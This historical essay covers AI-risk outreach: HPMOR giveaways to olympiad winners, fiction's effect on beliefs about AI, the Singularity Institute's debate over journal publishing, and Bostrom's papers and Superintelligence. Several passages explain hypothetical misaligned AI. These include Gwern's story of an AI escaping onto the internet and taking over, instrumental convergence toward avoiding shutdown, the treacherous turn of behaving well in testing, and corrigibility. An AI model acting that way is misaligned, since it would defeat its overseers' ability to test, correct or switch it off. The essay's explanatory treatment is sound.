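The replies about recruitment were less convincing. Habryka said it would be "actively bad" to try to persuade school students to join the community, and that he wanted them to think better and about the long term. But his evidence for the novel was largely that it brought people into the community. He also preferred mathematics olympiads to engineering contests partly because existing summer programmes could take students whom the book inspired. The critic was therefore right that recruitment was part of the case, though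 he may have been wrong about the cheapest way to recruit people.

Commenters also had a smaller disagreement about size, which is relevant to any long book. Several thought that a 2,000-page set weighing about two kilograms would put students off, and suggested a booklet of the opening chapters. Habryka replied that he had lent his own printed set to at least five people, and that perhaps one of them would have read it from a link or a booklet, though he wasn't very confident. Yagudin said there was no time to try both versions in Kyiv.

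The fund never paid for the books, although people still describe this as its grant. A private donor stepped in to pay for them before the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had to approve the fund's payments, had decided. The 2020 olympiad then took place remotely because of the pandemic. Samin, who had no part in the project, assumed that its organisers should have returned most of the money.

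### Giveaways since 2022

Samin had thousands of copies left over from the Russian printing, and in December 2022 he began sending them to students who had won international or Russian olympiads in mathematics, computer science and the natural sciences. The first 400 went out within weeks. About 250 of those students also asked for *Human Compatible*, a book on AI risk by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which Samin bought for them. This design was better than the 2019 one because students had to ask for the novel, so fewer copies went to people who wouldn't read them, and students curious about AI also got a book on the subject.

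The follow-up was much weaker. Mikhail Samin (2025), in *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners*, reported that he had contact details for 1,500 recipients, including more than 60 medallists from the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics, but no time to use them. The only message anyone had sent was an email about the Atlas Fellowship, a scholarship programme, to some of those still at school. A couple of them became fellows. He thought someone who spoke Russian and understood AI risk should go through the list and offer calls.

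Commenters on the post disagreed about the value of giving the novel to olympiad medallists, and no one had data to settle the question. One former medallist thought medallists weren't an especially useful audience and saw no value in giving the novel to potential alignment researchers. Another said the novel was part of the reason he had gone into AI safety ten years earlier. Samin's impression was that almost everyone of Russian origin now working on AI safety had come to it through the novel. If he is right, that is a striking result for a volunteer translation, but he was describing people he knew of, and he was most likely to hear about those who had come by that route.

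By then Samin had also sent 2,126 copies to Russian libraries. In 2026, in *What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR*, the organisers announced that over half of those who rated the books had given them ten out of ten. They had 5,500 copies left and were paying for the giveaway themselves, as the crowdfunded money had run out. The ratings are the closest thing to a measured result that any of the giveaways has produced, but they come from people who had asked for the book, sometimes after reading it online, and then chose to send a rating. They also measure only how much those people enjoyed the novel. A second question on the same form could have begun to show whether any of them now think differently about AI.

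The idea has spread beyond Russia. In *Let the kids read, we need to raise the sanity waterline*, an applicant on Manifund, a site where small projects look for funding, asked for money to print copies in India. He had helped run alignment seminars at Indian universities and called getting more people to read the novel one of the most effective things he could do. His evidence was again the number of alignment researchers who had started with it.

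### Stories that are about AI

Yudkowsky had a principled reason to be wary of putting AI in a story. He complained in his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that conversations about AI kept starting from *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, as if the films had reported real events. A scriptwriter chooses events because they make a good plot, so those events aren't evidence of what is likely. A story can still illustrate an idea that has support elsewhere, as his own burning building did.

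Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, tried to get round the problem in March 2022 with *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*. The title combines Clippy, Microsoft Office's old animated paperclip assistant, with the thought experiment of an AI that turns everything into paperclips. In the story, a researcher at an invented technology company runs a routine automated search for better machine-learning models. One of the models begins to act as the paperclip AI described in its training data, escapes onto the internet and takes over. Branwen linked the steps to real research papers so that sceptical readers could check whether each ingredient existed. The scenario AI 2027 later took this approach much further.

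The links make individual steps more credible, but they can't show that the steps would occur in that order, and a chain of plausible events can be very unlikely as a whole. Branwen's story also has so much jargon that it makes little sense to anyone who doesn't follow machine learning. A twelve-year-old can enjoy Yudkowsky's novel, but can also finish it without learning that anyone is worried about AI.

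Films reach far more people than either, and their viewers have included presidents. In June 1983, Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war, and asked his generals whether something like it could happen. His question led to a directive on computer security the following year. Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is a rogue AI, at Camp David in 2023. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the film had given Biden more to worry about. Biden signed an executive order on AI that October, though he had already spent months on the subject before seeing the film. Reagan's case also shows that viewers decide for themselves what to learn from a film. He focused on the teenager who broke into the computer. The machine's misunderstanding of its task, which is closer to the alignment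 problem, had no comparable effect on policy.

Experiments on other stories suggest that fiction can change beliefs. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) gave people a story about a psychiatric patient who murders a child in a shopping mall. Readers who became more absorbed in the story were more likely to hold beliefs that matched it, such as that psychiatric patients should have less freedom, and it made little difference whether the researchers labelled it as fact or fiction. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to persuade through fiction, but it is also worrying because the method works about as well for false beliefs as for true ones.

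The closest study on AI is Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter's (2018) survey of Americans about autonomous weapons. People who had seen more films with frightening armed AI were more opposed to such weapons, and the link was stronger when the researchers reminded them of the films first. But people who already dislike killer robots may choose different films, and opposing a weapon is very different from believing that AI could end humanity. An experiment could give Yudkowsky's novel to half of a group of willing readers and ask all of them about AI risk a year later. This would be cheap, especially if the person running it already had 5,500 spare copies.

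### One kind of reader

The novel appeals most to people who resemble its hero: young, bookish, good at mathematics and inclined to think most adults are not very bright. A commenter under the EA Forum copy of *I have thousands of copies of HPMOR in Russian* said that people with "nerdy/futurist personalities" were a natural fit, and suggested that Samin also try Harry Potter conventions, where visitors would have less influence on world affairs but be much more likely to read the book. The novel's narrow appeal was an advantage when the field needed a few dozen theorists, but it became a handicap when the field also needed lawyers, civil servants and people able to talk to them, and it probably contributed to the sameness that outside critics complain of.

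Transformer reports that many of today's most prominent researchers say Yudkowsky's writings, including the novel, were formative in their decision to join the field. This testimony is hard to interpret because, as with the Sequences, many of those readers were probably already looking for something of the kind.

Giving the book to teenagers creates a different problem. Yagudin said he hadn't approached the olympiads as an effective altruist because he was mindful of the reputational risks. That spared the students a sales pitch but made it harder for them to know who wanted them to read the novel and why. His application did propose including a leaflet about effective altruism or rationality, which would have given them some idea. Naomi Saphra, a machine-learning researcher, told Transformer that academics used to regard the alignment community with the suspicion they'd have of someone "trying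 to recruit you to their religion". She wasn't talking about the novel, but giving students a free four-volume set by an author with a cause is unlikely to dispel that impression.

The novel also invites ridicule. The pseudonymous blogger su3su2u1, in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review*, gave it 1.5 stars out of five. He admired some of the ways it reworked Rowling's plot but called the hero "Hariezer" because he thought Harry was just Eliezer Yudkowsky as a wizard. Critics of the giveaways can make the spending sound absurd just by mentioning "Harry Potter fan fiction", and an official or professor who hears that phrase first may never consider the argument about AI. Samin's readers didn't mind, since they had asked for a Harry Potter story, but the Singularity Institute also wanted to be taken seriously by academics, who would expect something else.

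## The Singularity Institute's argument over journals, 2011–2012

Early in 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, who had recently quit a job in IT to write about AI, posted advice to the Singularity Institute on LessWrong. He had read about 80 percent of the academic literature on machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave morally, and he thought the field still hadn't caught up with where Yudkowsky had been in 2001. He suspected the institute was partly to blame. In ten years it had published nothing in an established peer-reviewed journal, which he thought made it almost unique among research institutes of that age.

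The institute's academic publications included two chapters by Yudkowsky in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 Oxford University Press book that Bostrom co-edited, and conference papers by its staff. But Muehlhauser thought many donors knew the difference between a conference paper and a journal article.

### Five reasons to publish

Impressing donors was one of his five reasons. He also thought journal articles would make the institute's views look "less cult-like". When people asked why nobody just programs an AI to maximise human happiness, or similar questions, staff could hand over a short paper instead of dozens of interlocking blog posts. Articles might attract able outsiders such as the Dutch philosopher Gert-Jan Lokhorst, who perhaps had never heard of Yudkowsky, or didn't want to risk his time on work that hadn't passed peer review. They would also draw criticism, some of it correct.

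Muehlhauser had never published in a philosophy journal, so he passed on advice from published authors. The easiest way to publish was to find a co-author with a long record at a major university. Anyone else had to read hundreds of articles until the style became second nature, use the field's terms, and explain at the start what others had said about the question. They should send the third draft to the philosophers it discussed, who would probably reply with comments within a month or two. A newcomer should begin with less prestigious journals, work up to specialist ones such as *Minds and Machines*, and not expect much success with *Noûs* or the *Journal of Philosophy*. Muehlhauser called the reading "a godawful slog" and suggested that people with ideas team up with people who enjoyed research.

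### Rewriting "Coherent Extrapolated Volition"

Muehlhauser worked through one example, Yudkowsky's 2004 paper on coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal behind the magic mirror's inscription in the Harry Potter novel. Yudkowsky hadn't written the paper for a journal, and Muehlhauser imagined the two of them now doing so.

Yudkowsky had explained "volition" with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. You choose box A because you guess the diamond is there, but it is in box B. You decide to take A, but your volition, in his sense, is to take B. Muehlhauser pointed out that philosophers already had words for this. You want the diamond as an end and box A only as a means, and your informed desire, what you would want if you knew the relevant facts, is for box B. A referee would ask why the paper needed a new term and would expect it to cite the many people who had used the old ones.

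The word "extrapolation" was a more serious problem because Yudkowsky used it for two processes. In the box example, someone corrects a false belief and works out what follows from an end you already have. But he also wanted to include what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up together for longer. That could change the ends themselves. For example, a man might want revenge on whoever robbed him and think it was his brother. If he learns that it was a neighbour, he still wants revenge, but on the neighbour. If he had grown up in a kinder family, he might not want revenge at all.

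The distinction affects which objections apply. An AI could find out who robbed him, but there may be no single fact about who he would have become, and he could reasonably ask why he should obey a person he never was. David Sobel, a philosopher whose work Muehlhauser recommended, had raised another difficulty for theories of fully informed desire. To compare two lives, you would have to know what each is like from the inside, and living one may spoil your ability to appreciate the other. Yudkowsky cited nobody in his paper and did not answer these objections.

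Muehlhauser also translated smaller terms, changing Yudkowsky's "spread" to "uncertainty" and his "muddle" to "inconsistency." The paper would have to mention the two dozen or so earlier works on giving machines ethical goals and use one of the names their writers had proposed for the subject. An article on the complexity of wishes would need to cite neuroscientists who study pleasure and desire, whereas Yudkowsky had relied on readers' intuitions.

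Yudkowsky agreed that the 2004 paper needed rewriting, but he suspected that anyone who published in a philosophy journal would then have to write a separate essay for people who wanted to understand the idea. He had tried to read Sobel's paper and given up after a couple of pages. He cared about reaching the general public and competent AI researchers. Muehlhauser answered that those researchers read *Minds and Machines*, and that he found ordinary philosophy easier to follow than Yudkowsky's paper.

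The best evidence on this point came from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often wrote on LessWrong. He searched for the terms Muehlhauser had supplied and found that some of his own objections to Yudkowsky's theory were standard. One reader's search is a small test, but it shows that the private vocabulary had led people on the forum to work out for themselves criticisms they could have looked up.

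### A quick reversal

Muehlhauser soon changed his mind. By 12 April 2011 he had posted *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* (SIAI was the institute's abbreviation), which gave four reasons. He argued that texts on websites, such as Yudkowsky's posts and Bostrom's preprints, seemed to have got more attention and done more good than their counterparts in journals. Journal articles took a lot of time, money and expertise. They also had to get past editors' dislike of novelty and reviewers' biases. Finally, it was easier to work with academics who had already overcome those obstacles, as Carl Shulman of the institute was doing.

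A commenter asked whether he would argue the case as fully as he had argued the opposite one, and he said he probably wouldn't take the time. Others objected that Bostrom's preprints had presumably gone on to appear in journals, so their success online didn't show that journals were useless, and that the institute would be publishing in journals after all if Shulman became a co-author. Another commenter asked how much extra work it took to make a finished article fit for a journal, but got no figure.

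Commenters gave evidence that both self-published and formally published work could attract attention. One had just read a dissertation from Rutgers, which he said had the second-ranked philosophy department in the world. Its introduction named three inspirations, Mill's *On Liberty*, Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and Yudkowsky's self-published *Creating Friendly AI*. He still thought the institute should publish in mainstream venues. Another found on Google Scholar that Yudkowsky's two chapters in the Oxford book had overtaken his much older online tutorial on probability.

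They also argued about Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in topology, in preprints that he posted in 2002 and 2003 and never submitted to a journal. His case is weaker evidence than it seems that a correct argument doesn't need a journal. Other mathematicians published full versions of the proof, and the institute offering a million-dollar prize for it waited until those had stood for several years. Perelman also already had a reputation, which the Singularity Institute mostly lacked in 2011, and one commenter wondered whether anyone would have noticed the same preprints from a stranger.

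### An outside evaluator

Muehlhauser joined the staff in September 2011 and was executive director by December, so the decision was soon largely his. On LessWrong, readers discussed the question *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?* One reader wanted the institute to publish its reasons for every major strategic decision and the measures it used to judge its own work.

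Holden Karnofsky made much the same complaint with more effect, because he had co-founded GiveWell, which advises donors on where to give. GiveWell (2010) had already said that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed them off, but that the institute wasn't a strong opportunity for donors. In May 2012, Karnofsky (2012) went further in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*. He wrote that the institute's central claims were wrong as well as badly argued, and that its work might make a catastrophe more likely. For instance, he thought developers could build AI as a tool, like a map program that suggests a route and leaves the driving to you, and that the institute had never addressed this possibility.

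Karnofsky also criticised the organisation itself, in a passage that a LessWrong user reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*. He argued that because the institute existed partly to raise awareness of AI risk, its failure to produce clear and compelling arguments counted against its competence. It published little per person, and its core staff seemed more interested in LessWrong posts and rationality training. Yudkowsky was apparently busy with popular books. Its best-known supporters, the investor Peter Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, didn't seem to share its specific views. Karnofsky was also bothered by a 2009 theft that had cost the institute $118,803, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

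Karnofsky never asked the institute to publish in journals, though his criticism can look like an argument for doing so. He had read and enjoyed most of the Sequences, and he didn't dismiss them for lacking peer review. "Publish more papers" was his example of a very vague goal. He wanted endorsements from impressive people who agreed with the specific claims, or inventions that someone would pay for. His underlying worry was that the institute took feedback mainly from people who already shared its outlook. Journal referees could have helped, since the institute wouldn't have chosen them.

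Commenting on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser replied that Karnofsky's objections were either correct or mistakes that the institute had never answered "in clear argumentative writing". He counted the argument about tools among the mistakes. He recalled that when he phoned the institute's advisers as its new director, most of them said nobody there had ever asked them for advice. Another commenter said that the institute's visiting fellows programme had scored people on LessWrong votes and conference papers, and had given no points for improving the organisation.

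### Papers as a way to hold a discussion

In June 2012 Alyssa Vance, a LessWrong contributor, listed eleven reasons why academic papers were "a terrible way to discuss Friendly AI". She said she didn't oppose publishing them, since they could bring prestige or satisfy a funder, but was writing about how people spread, criticise and build on ideas. Ideas like those in the Sequences depend on one another, so a writer needs to hear about mistakes before building on them. Vance compared this to releasing software. Karnofsky had published his critique on LessWrong, and Yudkowsky had answered it at length in about three weeks.

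One of her weaker points was that papers state their conclusion in the abstract and then argue for it, which she thought broke a LessWrong rule against settling on an answer before looking for reasons. Several commenters who had written papers replied that authors write the abstract last. An experimental psychologist added that researchers discuss their work at conferences and in seminars rather than in papers, and read the published paper later to see what another group has established.

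Muehlhauser agreed with much of this. He wrote that the institute hardly ever discussed its ideas in papers. The day before, he had talked for three hours with Yudkowsky, Anna Salamon and Paul Christiano, a young theoretical computer scientist. They had covered more than a 20-page paper could because they shared a lot of background knowledge that nobody had written up. But he thought this was a reason to write papers, since people without that background couldn't follow the discussion. He linked to both of his 2011 posts and said he no longer agreed with either.

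He didn't explain what had changed, but his aims had narrowed. In 2011 he had wanted an academic field to catch up with Yudkowsky. Now he didn't care about average prestige in academia, only about whether "some particular people" thought the institute credible enough to read. Papers were mainly a form of outreach for the Singularity Institute. He thought they would interest clever people whom cheaper methods missed, save staff from explaining everything in person, lend some prestige, show that the institute could do research, and force its writers to be clear. He noticed afterwards that he had left producing original research off the list.

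### The arguments side by side

Between them, the four texts and the replies to them cover most of what people in the field have since said about peer review.

| Issue | Against journals | For journals | What the claims rest on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Publication takes months or years, and a forum reply takes hours | Authors can post a preprint as soon as they finish it | Publication times that anyone can look up |
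| Cost | Authors read hundreds of articles and then revise for referees | A well-referenced blog post takes nearly as much work | One student's story against Muehlhauser's judgement |
| Access | Readers outside universities pay $30 or more per article | The institute put all its papers on its website for free | Prices and a website that anyone can check |
| Readership | An average LessWrong post gets more views than an academic book has copies | Many people read each library copy, and more read papers online | Impression, with no figures for the institute's own papers |
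| Credibility | Academic prestige depends mostly on elite affiliations, which the institute lacked | Busy scientists use peer review to decide what to read | Mostly impression |
| Clarity | Jargon shuts out everyone except specialists | Authors have to define terms and show their sources | Papers and posts that anyone can compare |
| Conformity | Academia punishes people who leave the usual path | Some journals already print such work | Anecdotes against a few acceptances |
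| Recruits | Almost none of the institute's staff came from academia | Several important people came through papers | A staff list against two names |

Vance was right about the delays and the paywalls, but they did the institute little harm. If authors post a paper the day they finish it, readers can get it as quickly as a forum post, whatever the journal does later. One reader complained that having to open a PDF was nearly as bad as a paywall. Muehlhauser had asked his typesetters what web versions would cost, and decided that making them wasn't worth it yet.

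The time papers take is a better argument against journals. Vance knew a graduate student who had spent hundreds of hours over a full year trying to get one paper published. Muehlhauser replied that students put up with this because their careers depend on particular journals, whereas the institute could walk away from any editor who wanted 30 hours of pointless revisions. That answers the worry about referees, but not the worry about the time it takes to write in an academic style. According to Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky found such writing very difficult. Yudkowsky had said in 2011 that only he and Shulman could do it at all. If Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known writer, spent a month on citations, he would lose a month of other work. Nobody tried to estimate this loss, although the institute could have recorded the hours.

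Both sides compared readership loosely. Vance compared views of a web page with copies of a book, although a view may last only ten seconds. Muehlhauser said far more people read the institute's papers on its website than in the journals and books that published them. That is plausible, but if so, the journals provided approval and refereeing but very few of the readers.

Muehlhauser asked Vance to imagine a busy academic who receives *Creating Friendly AI* from one person and a referenced chapter from another. He thought the academic would obviously take the chapter more seriously. Vance doubted that lack of peer review was the real reason such people stayed away, and suspected that most of them would find another reason. She asked for examples of people who had used peer review as a filter and then become useful to the community. Muehlhauser said he had evidence but not permission to share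 it. Karnofsky is a partial counterexample to Muehlhauser's view, because he read a huge amount of unreviewed material before deciding that he was unimpressed. But he did so as a professional evaluator of charities, and few physicists would read that much.

The argument that journals make writing clearer holds up best, since readers can check it. Muehlhauser complained that the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky had "5 different ways to interpret every other paragraph" and no references to settle which was meant. The dispute over the Outcome Pump, eleven years later, was about that kind of ambiguity. Vance answered, correctly, that someone could write a careful blog post with citations. Muehlhauser replied that people rarely do so unless something makes them. Referees did some of this for him. He ignored their useless comments on his two chapters for a Springer book, but thought the useful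 ones made the chapters much better. Vance and Muehlhauser's disagreement came up again in the 2020s in the discussion of *Publish or perish*, where one writer doubted that getting papers through peer review was the solution and another complained of sub-par forum posts.

Vance's argument about conformity relied on a well-known letter in which a chemistry professor demanded longer hours from a member of his lab, and on the physicist Lee Smolin's complaints about string theory. Both concern academic careers, which the institute's staff weren't seeking. Their own experience was milder. Muehlhauser feared that *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main professional society for computing, would turn down an article he had written with Bostrom because it was too philosophical and left no room to answer the common objections. That would be a rejection for fit and length, which an author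 can usually get around by submitting elsewhere, though this takes time.

### Who came through papers

Recruitment mattered most to a small institute, and both sides could cite particular people as evidence. Vance pointed out that Salamon was the only one of the institute's directors and staff with an academic background, and that she had dropped out of her PhD to work there. Vance inferred from this that papers were a poor way to find people. But the institute had published almost nothing in journals, so nobody should have expected papers to bring in many people. The staff list shows that blogs and mailing lists could recruit people, but not whether journal papers could.

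Muehlhauser said he was slowly surveying the important people working on risks to humanity's survival, and that many of them had been strongly influenced by Yudkowsky's two Oxford chapters or by Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*. When Vance asked who, Muehlhauser named two people who wouldn't mind being named, Nick Beckstead and Jason Matheny. *Astronomical Waste*, a 2003 article in the philosophy journal *Utilitas*, had influenced both. Bostrom argues there that, because so many people could live in the future, even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction does more good than speeding up technological progress.

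Muehlhauser named only two people, chose them from data he never showed, and reported the article's influence on their behalf. As with the Harry Potter novel, he looked only at people who had joined. But both were valuable recruits. Beckstead became a programme officer at Open Philanthropy and later ran Bankman-Fried's fund. Matheny later directed the agency that funds research for American intelligence services, and then the RAND Corporation, a large policy research organisation. If one article did bring in both, it probably did more for the field than most blogs.

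Even then, the article is weak evidence for the value of peer review, because Bostrom had posted it free on his own website and it isn't mainly about AI. One commenter said Bostrom's papers had made him much more interested in the subject, partly because of the prestige of peer review but mostly because they were clear, rigorous and self-contained. Bostrom could have written them that way without a referee, though few of the institute's own writers had done so.

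### What the institute published

The institute's papers did start to appear in 2012. Springer's *Singularity Hypotheses*, an edited volume of reviewed chapters, included *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* by Muehlhauser and Salamon and *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* by Muehlhauser and Louie Helm. The second was the referenced chapter that Muehlhauser had compared with *Creating Friendly AI*. In the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, Shulman and Bostrom discussed what we can learn from evolution about how hard it is to build AI. Kaj Sotala, who wrote for the institute, had two articles in the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*, one with Harri Valpola. Joshua Fox, an associate of the institute, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued in the philosophy journal *Topoi* that AI needed safety engineering more than machine ethics.

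More journal articles followed in 2014. Muehlhauser and Bostrom's *Why We Need Friendly AI*, probably the article they had meant for *Communications of the ACM*, came out in *Think*, a philosophy journal for general readers. Sotala, Armstrong and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined famous predictions about AI in the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*. At the end of the year *Physica Scripta*, a physics journal, published Sotala and Yampolskiy's long survey of proposed responses to the risk. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter on the ethics of AI appeared that year in a Cambridge University Press handbook.

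By then the institute, now called MIRI, had turned mainly to mathematics, so its new work went to conferences. Benja Fallenstein and Soares gave a paper on self-reference at the 2014 conference on artificial general intelligence, a small meeting whose regulars already took the idea seriously. MIRI's researchers had two more papers there in 2015, as well as one at a conference on logic and rationality and one at a conference on computer-checked proofs. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong presented *Corrigibility* at a workshop of the 2015 AAAI conference, one of the main meetings in AI. They call an AI system corrigible if it doesn't resist when people try to correct it or switch it off.

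This was a respectable output for a small organisation that had started from nothing, but much less than Muehlhauser had imagined in 2011. The articles were scattered across journals in philosophy, physics and consciousness studies, so few specialists would have come across more than one. Many had a university co-author, which both of his 2011 posts had recommended, for opposite reasons. *Corrigibility* is probably the best known, and researchers still use the term. It appeared at a workshop, where review is usually light, which suggests that a useful concept mattered more than strict review.

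It is harder to say whether the papers won over donors. Karnofsky went on to run Open Philanthropy, which made its first large grants to MIRI several years after his critique. But by then Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*, and well-known scientists had begun to worry about AI in public, so the grants would be weak evidence that publishing in journals won over donors.

Muehlhauser eventually did part of the work on his own example. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), he and Chris Williamson compared Yudkowsky's proposal with the philosophical literature on informed desire and considered how the proposal might answer Sobel's objections. MIRI published the paper on its own website.

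## Nick Bostrom: from philosophy papers to Superintelligence

By the time the Singularity Institute was debating whether to publish in journals, Bostrom had been publishing on AI risk for a decade. He wrote in the style of academic philosophy, published the papers where scholars could cite them, and posted them free on his website. In 2014 he turned the argument into a book, *Superintelligence*, which general readers bought.

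Four of the papers contained most of the argument. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom defined the class of disaster that includes an AI catastrophe. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he used the example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that utilitarians should care more about safe progress than fast progress. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he explained why a very intelligent machine could have strange goals, and why almost any goal could make it dangerous.

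| Paper | Where it appeared | Review |
|---|---|---|
| *Existential Risks*, 2002 | *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, a small journal that Bostrom had co-founded | Anonymous referees |
| *Ethical Issues*, 2003 | Conference volume of an institute for systems research and cybernetics | Probably light |
| *Astronomical Waste*, 2003 | *Utilitas*, Cambridge University Press's journal on utilitarianism | Ordinary journal refereeing |
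| *The Superintelligent Will*, 2012 | *Minds and Machines*, in a special issue drawn from a conference | Invited paper, reviewed through the conference |

### Four papers in four kinds of venue

Bostrom defined an existential risk as a threat that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In the 2002 paper, he listed possible causes of sudden extinction, ranked roughly by probability. He put a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. In his example, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. He thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25 percent. He also wanted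 to raise public awareness of existential risks, and complained that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about these risks.

According to the *Journal History* of the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies (the journal's current name), Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded it in 1998 as *The Journal of Transhumanism*, for people who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. It was meant for subjects that mainstream journals avoid, and it has accepted roughly a fifth of submissions. Robin Hanson took over as editor within months. In a public message, *Seeking reviewers for J. of Transhumanism* (Hanson, 1998), he said the journal had published two articles and asked anyone with relevant expertise to send him a paragraph about themselves.

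Oxford's online archive lists Bostrom's paper as peer reviewed, but the referees probably came from a fairly small circle. Bostrom had presented the paper to a gathering at the Foresight Institute, a group interested in nanotechnology, and posted a draft asking for comments. The people he thanked include Hanson and Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, but also the philosophers Peter Singer and Keith DeRose. That was a wider group than most forum posts get, though not a random sample of philosophers.

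*Ethical Issues* is six pages long, and Bostrom called it a "cartoonish sketch". He argued that a superintelligence with a single goal, such as making paperclips, would resist any attempt to change that goal, because a changed machine would make fewer paperclips. For the same reason, a friendly superintelligence should stay friendly. He cited two of Yudkowsky's web pages, including *Creating Friendly AI*, so later scholars could cite a published paper for ideas that had first circulated online. Wiley-Blackwell reprinted the paper in a 2009 anthology on science fiction and philosophy (Future of Humanity Institute, 2015), which probably reached more students than the original volume did.

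Bostrom concluded the paper by saying that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", which may surprise readers who know him as a pessimist. He reasoned that if nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive the dangers of both, whereas a superintelligence that came first might deal with those of nanotechnology.

The arithmetic in *Astronomical Waste* shows why Bostrom still put safety ahead of speed. Suppose people could settle the nearby universe and live there happily for a billion years, a cautious figure because galaxies last for billions. Starting ten million years late would lose one percent of that future, and cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would, on average, gain as much. That reduction in risk is therefore worth a delay of about ten million years, far longer than any delay people are likely to choose.

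The conclusion depends on counting the absence of a future happy person as a loss. Someone who cares only about people already alive has more reason to hurry, because those people could die before the benefits arrive. Bostrom discussed this view too, and a referee at *Utilitas* would naturally raise it. In *Letter from the Editor* (2019), a later editor of the journal described deciding whether to send papers to reviewers before seeing the author's name, and gave an acceptance rate of 18.8 percent. That is close to the rate at the transhumanist journal, but acceptance rates are hard to interpret without knowing who submits.

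### Strange goals, ordinary means

*The Superintelligent Will* has had the most lasting effect on how people argue about AI risk. Bostrom defended two claims in it. One, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals, so an agent can be extremely good at counting grains of sand and never wonder whether it should. Bostrom argued that this holds even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational being, because a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever it takes to grasp them.

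The instrumental convergence thesis is that machines with very different goals would have reasons to pursue many of the same means. A machine whose only goal is to calculate more digits of pi would produce fewer digits if someone switched it off or gave it a different goal, and more if it had more computers. It therefore has reasons to avoid being switched off, protect its goal and acquire hardware, even though it doesn't value its own survival. A machine that makes paperclips or cures diseases would have much the same reasons. Bostrom credited the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro with the idea but disliked Omohundro's word "drives", noting that most people have good reasons to file a tax return but nobody says they have a drive to do it.

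Together the claims give reason to doubt that a clever enough machine would be wise, and they explain how a harmless-sounding goal could lead to conflict with people. But the first claim, as Bostrom said, is about what is possible. It isn't a prediction of which goals a particular way of building AI will produce. He also listed cases in which an agent would change its own goals, for instance to win the trust of others. Many later disputes have been about how much of the danger follows from possibility alone.

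Muehlhauser had recommended *Minds and Machines*, among other journals, in 2011. Bostrom published there by a friendlier route than the one Muehlhauser had described to newcomers. Müller (2012) wrote in *Introduction* that the special issue contained "leading invited papers" from a conference he had organised in Thessaloniki in October 2011. The conference's website, PT-AI, lists Bostrom as an invited speaker and programme committee member. It also lists an Oxford programme as a sponsor, which Bostrom had founded in 2011, according to Wikipedia's *Nick Bostrom*.

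The organisers said the papers had passed two stages of review, but the process was very different from sending a manuscript to an editor who has never heard of the author. The same issue did at least include a paper by an opponent, Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known philosophical critic of AI, who warned against treating early successes as proof that the rest would follow.

### What the book added

*Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September. Until then, anyone who wanted the whole argument about AI risk had to assemble it from Bostrom's papers, Yudkowsky's posts and a few chapters in edited books. Bostrom put the argument in order, so readers could see for the first time how its steps depended on each other.

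He begins with the routes to superintelligence, including AI, the copying of human brains into software, and genetic selection. Next he asks how fast a machine might pass from human level to far beyond it, and offers a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While people do all the work, effort grows slowly, and so does the machine's intelligence. Once the machine does most of the work, effort rises with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth becomes exponential, as with compound interest. If improvement also gets easier, growth is faster still. If it gets harder quickly enough, there is no explosion, which is roughly what Hanson expected of a single project improving itself. The equation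 shows what the two sides disagree about, but it can't settle the matter, because nobody in 2014 had good measurements of either quantity.

A project that gets far enough ahead might then be able to shape the future alone. The two theses from 2012 explain why that could go badly. Bostrom adds what he calls the treacherous turn. A weak machine with bad goals has a reason to behave well until people can no longer switch it off. Good behaviour during testing is therefore poor evidence that a machine is safe. Most of the rest of the book is about possible remedies, such as confining the machine, limiting its abilities or giving it better goals, and Bostrom finds serious problems with each. One of the proposals he examines at length is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition.

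The book also let him write in ways that journal editors would have resisted. He opened with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl to help them build nests. One of them suggests working out how to tame an owl before looking for an egg, but the others fly off to find one anyway. In the preface, he admitted that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong" and that he hadn't quite managed to make it easy to read.

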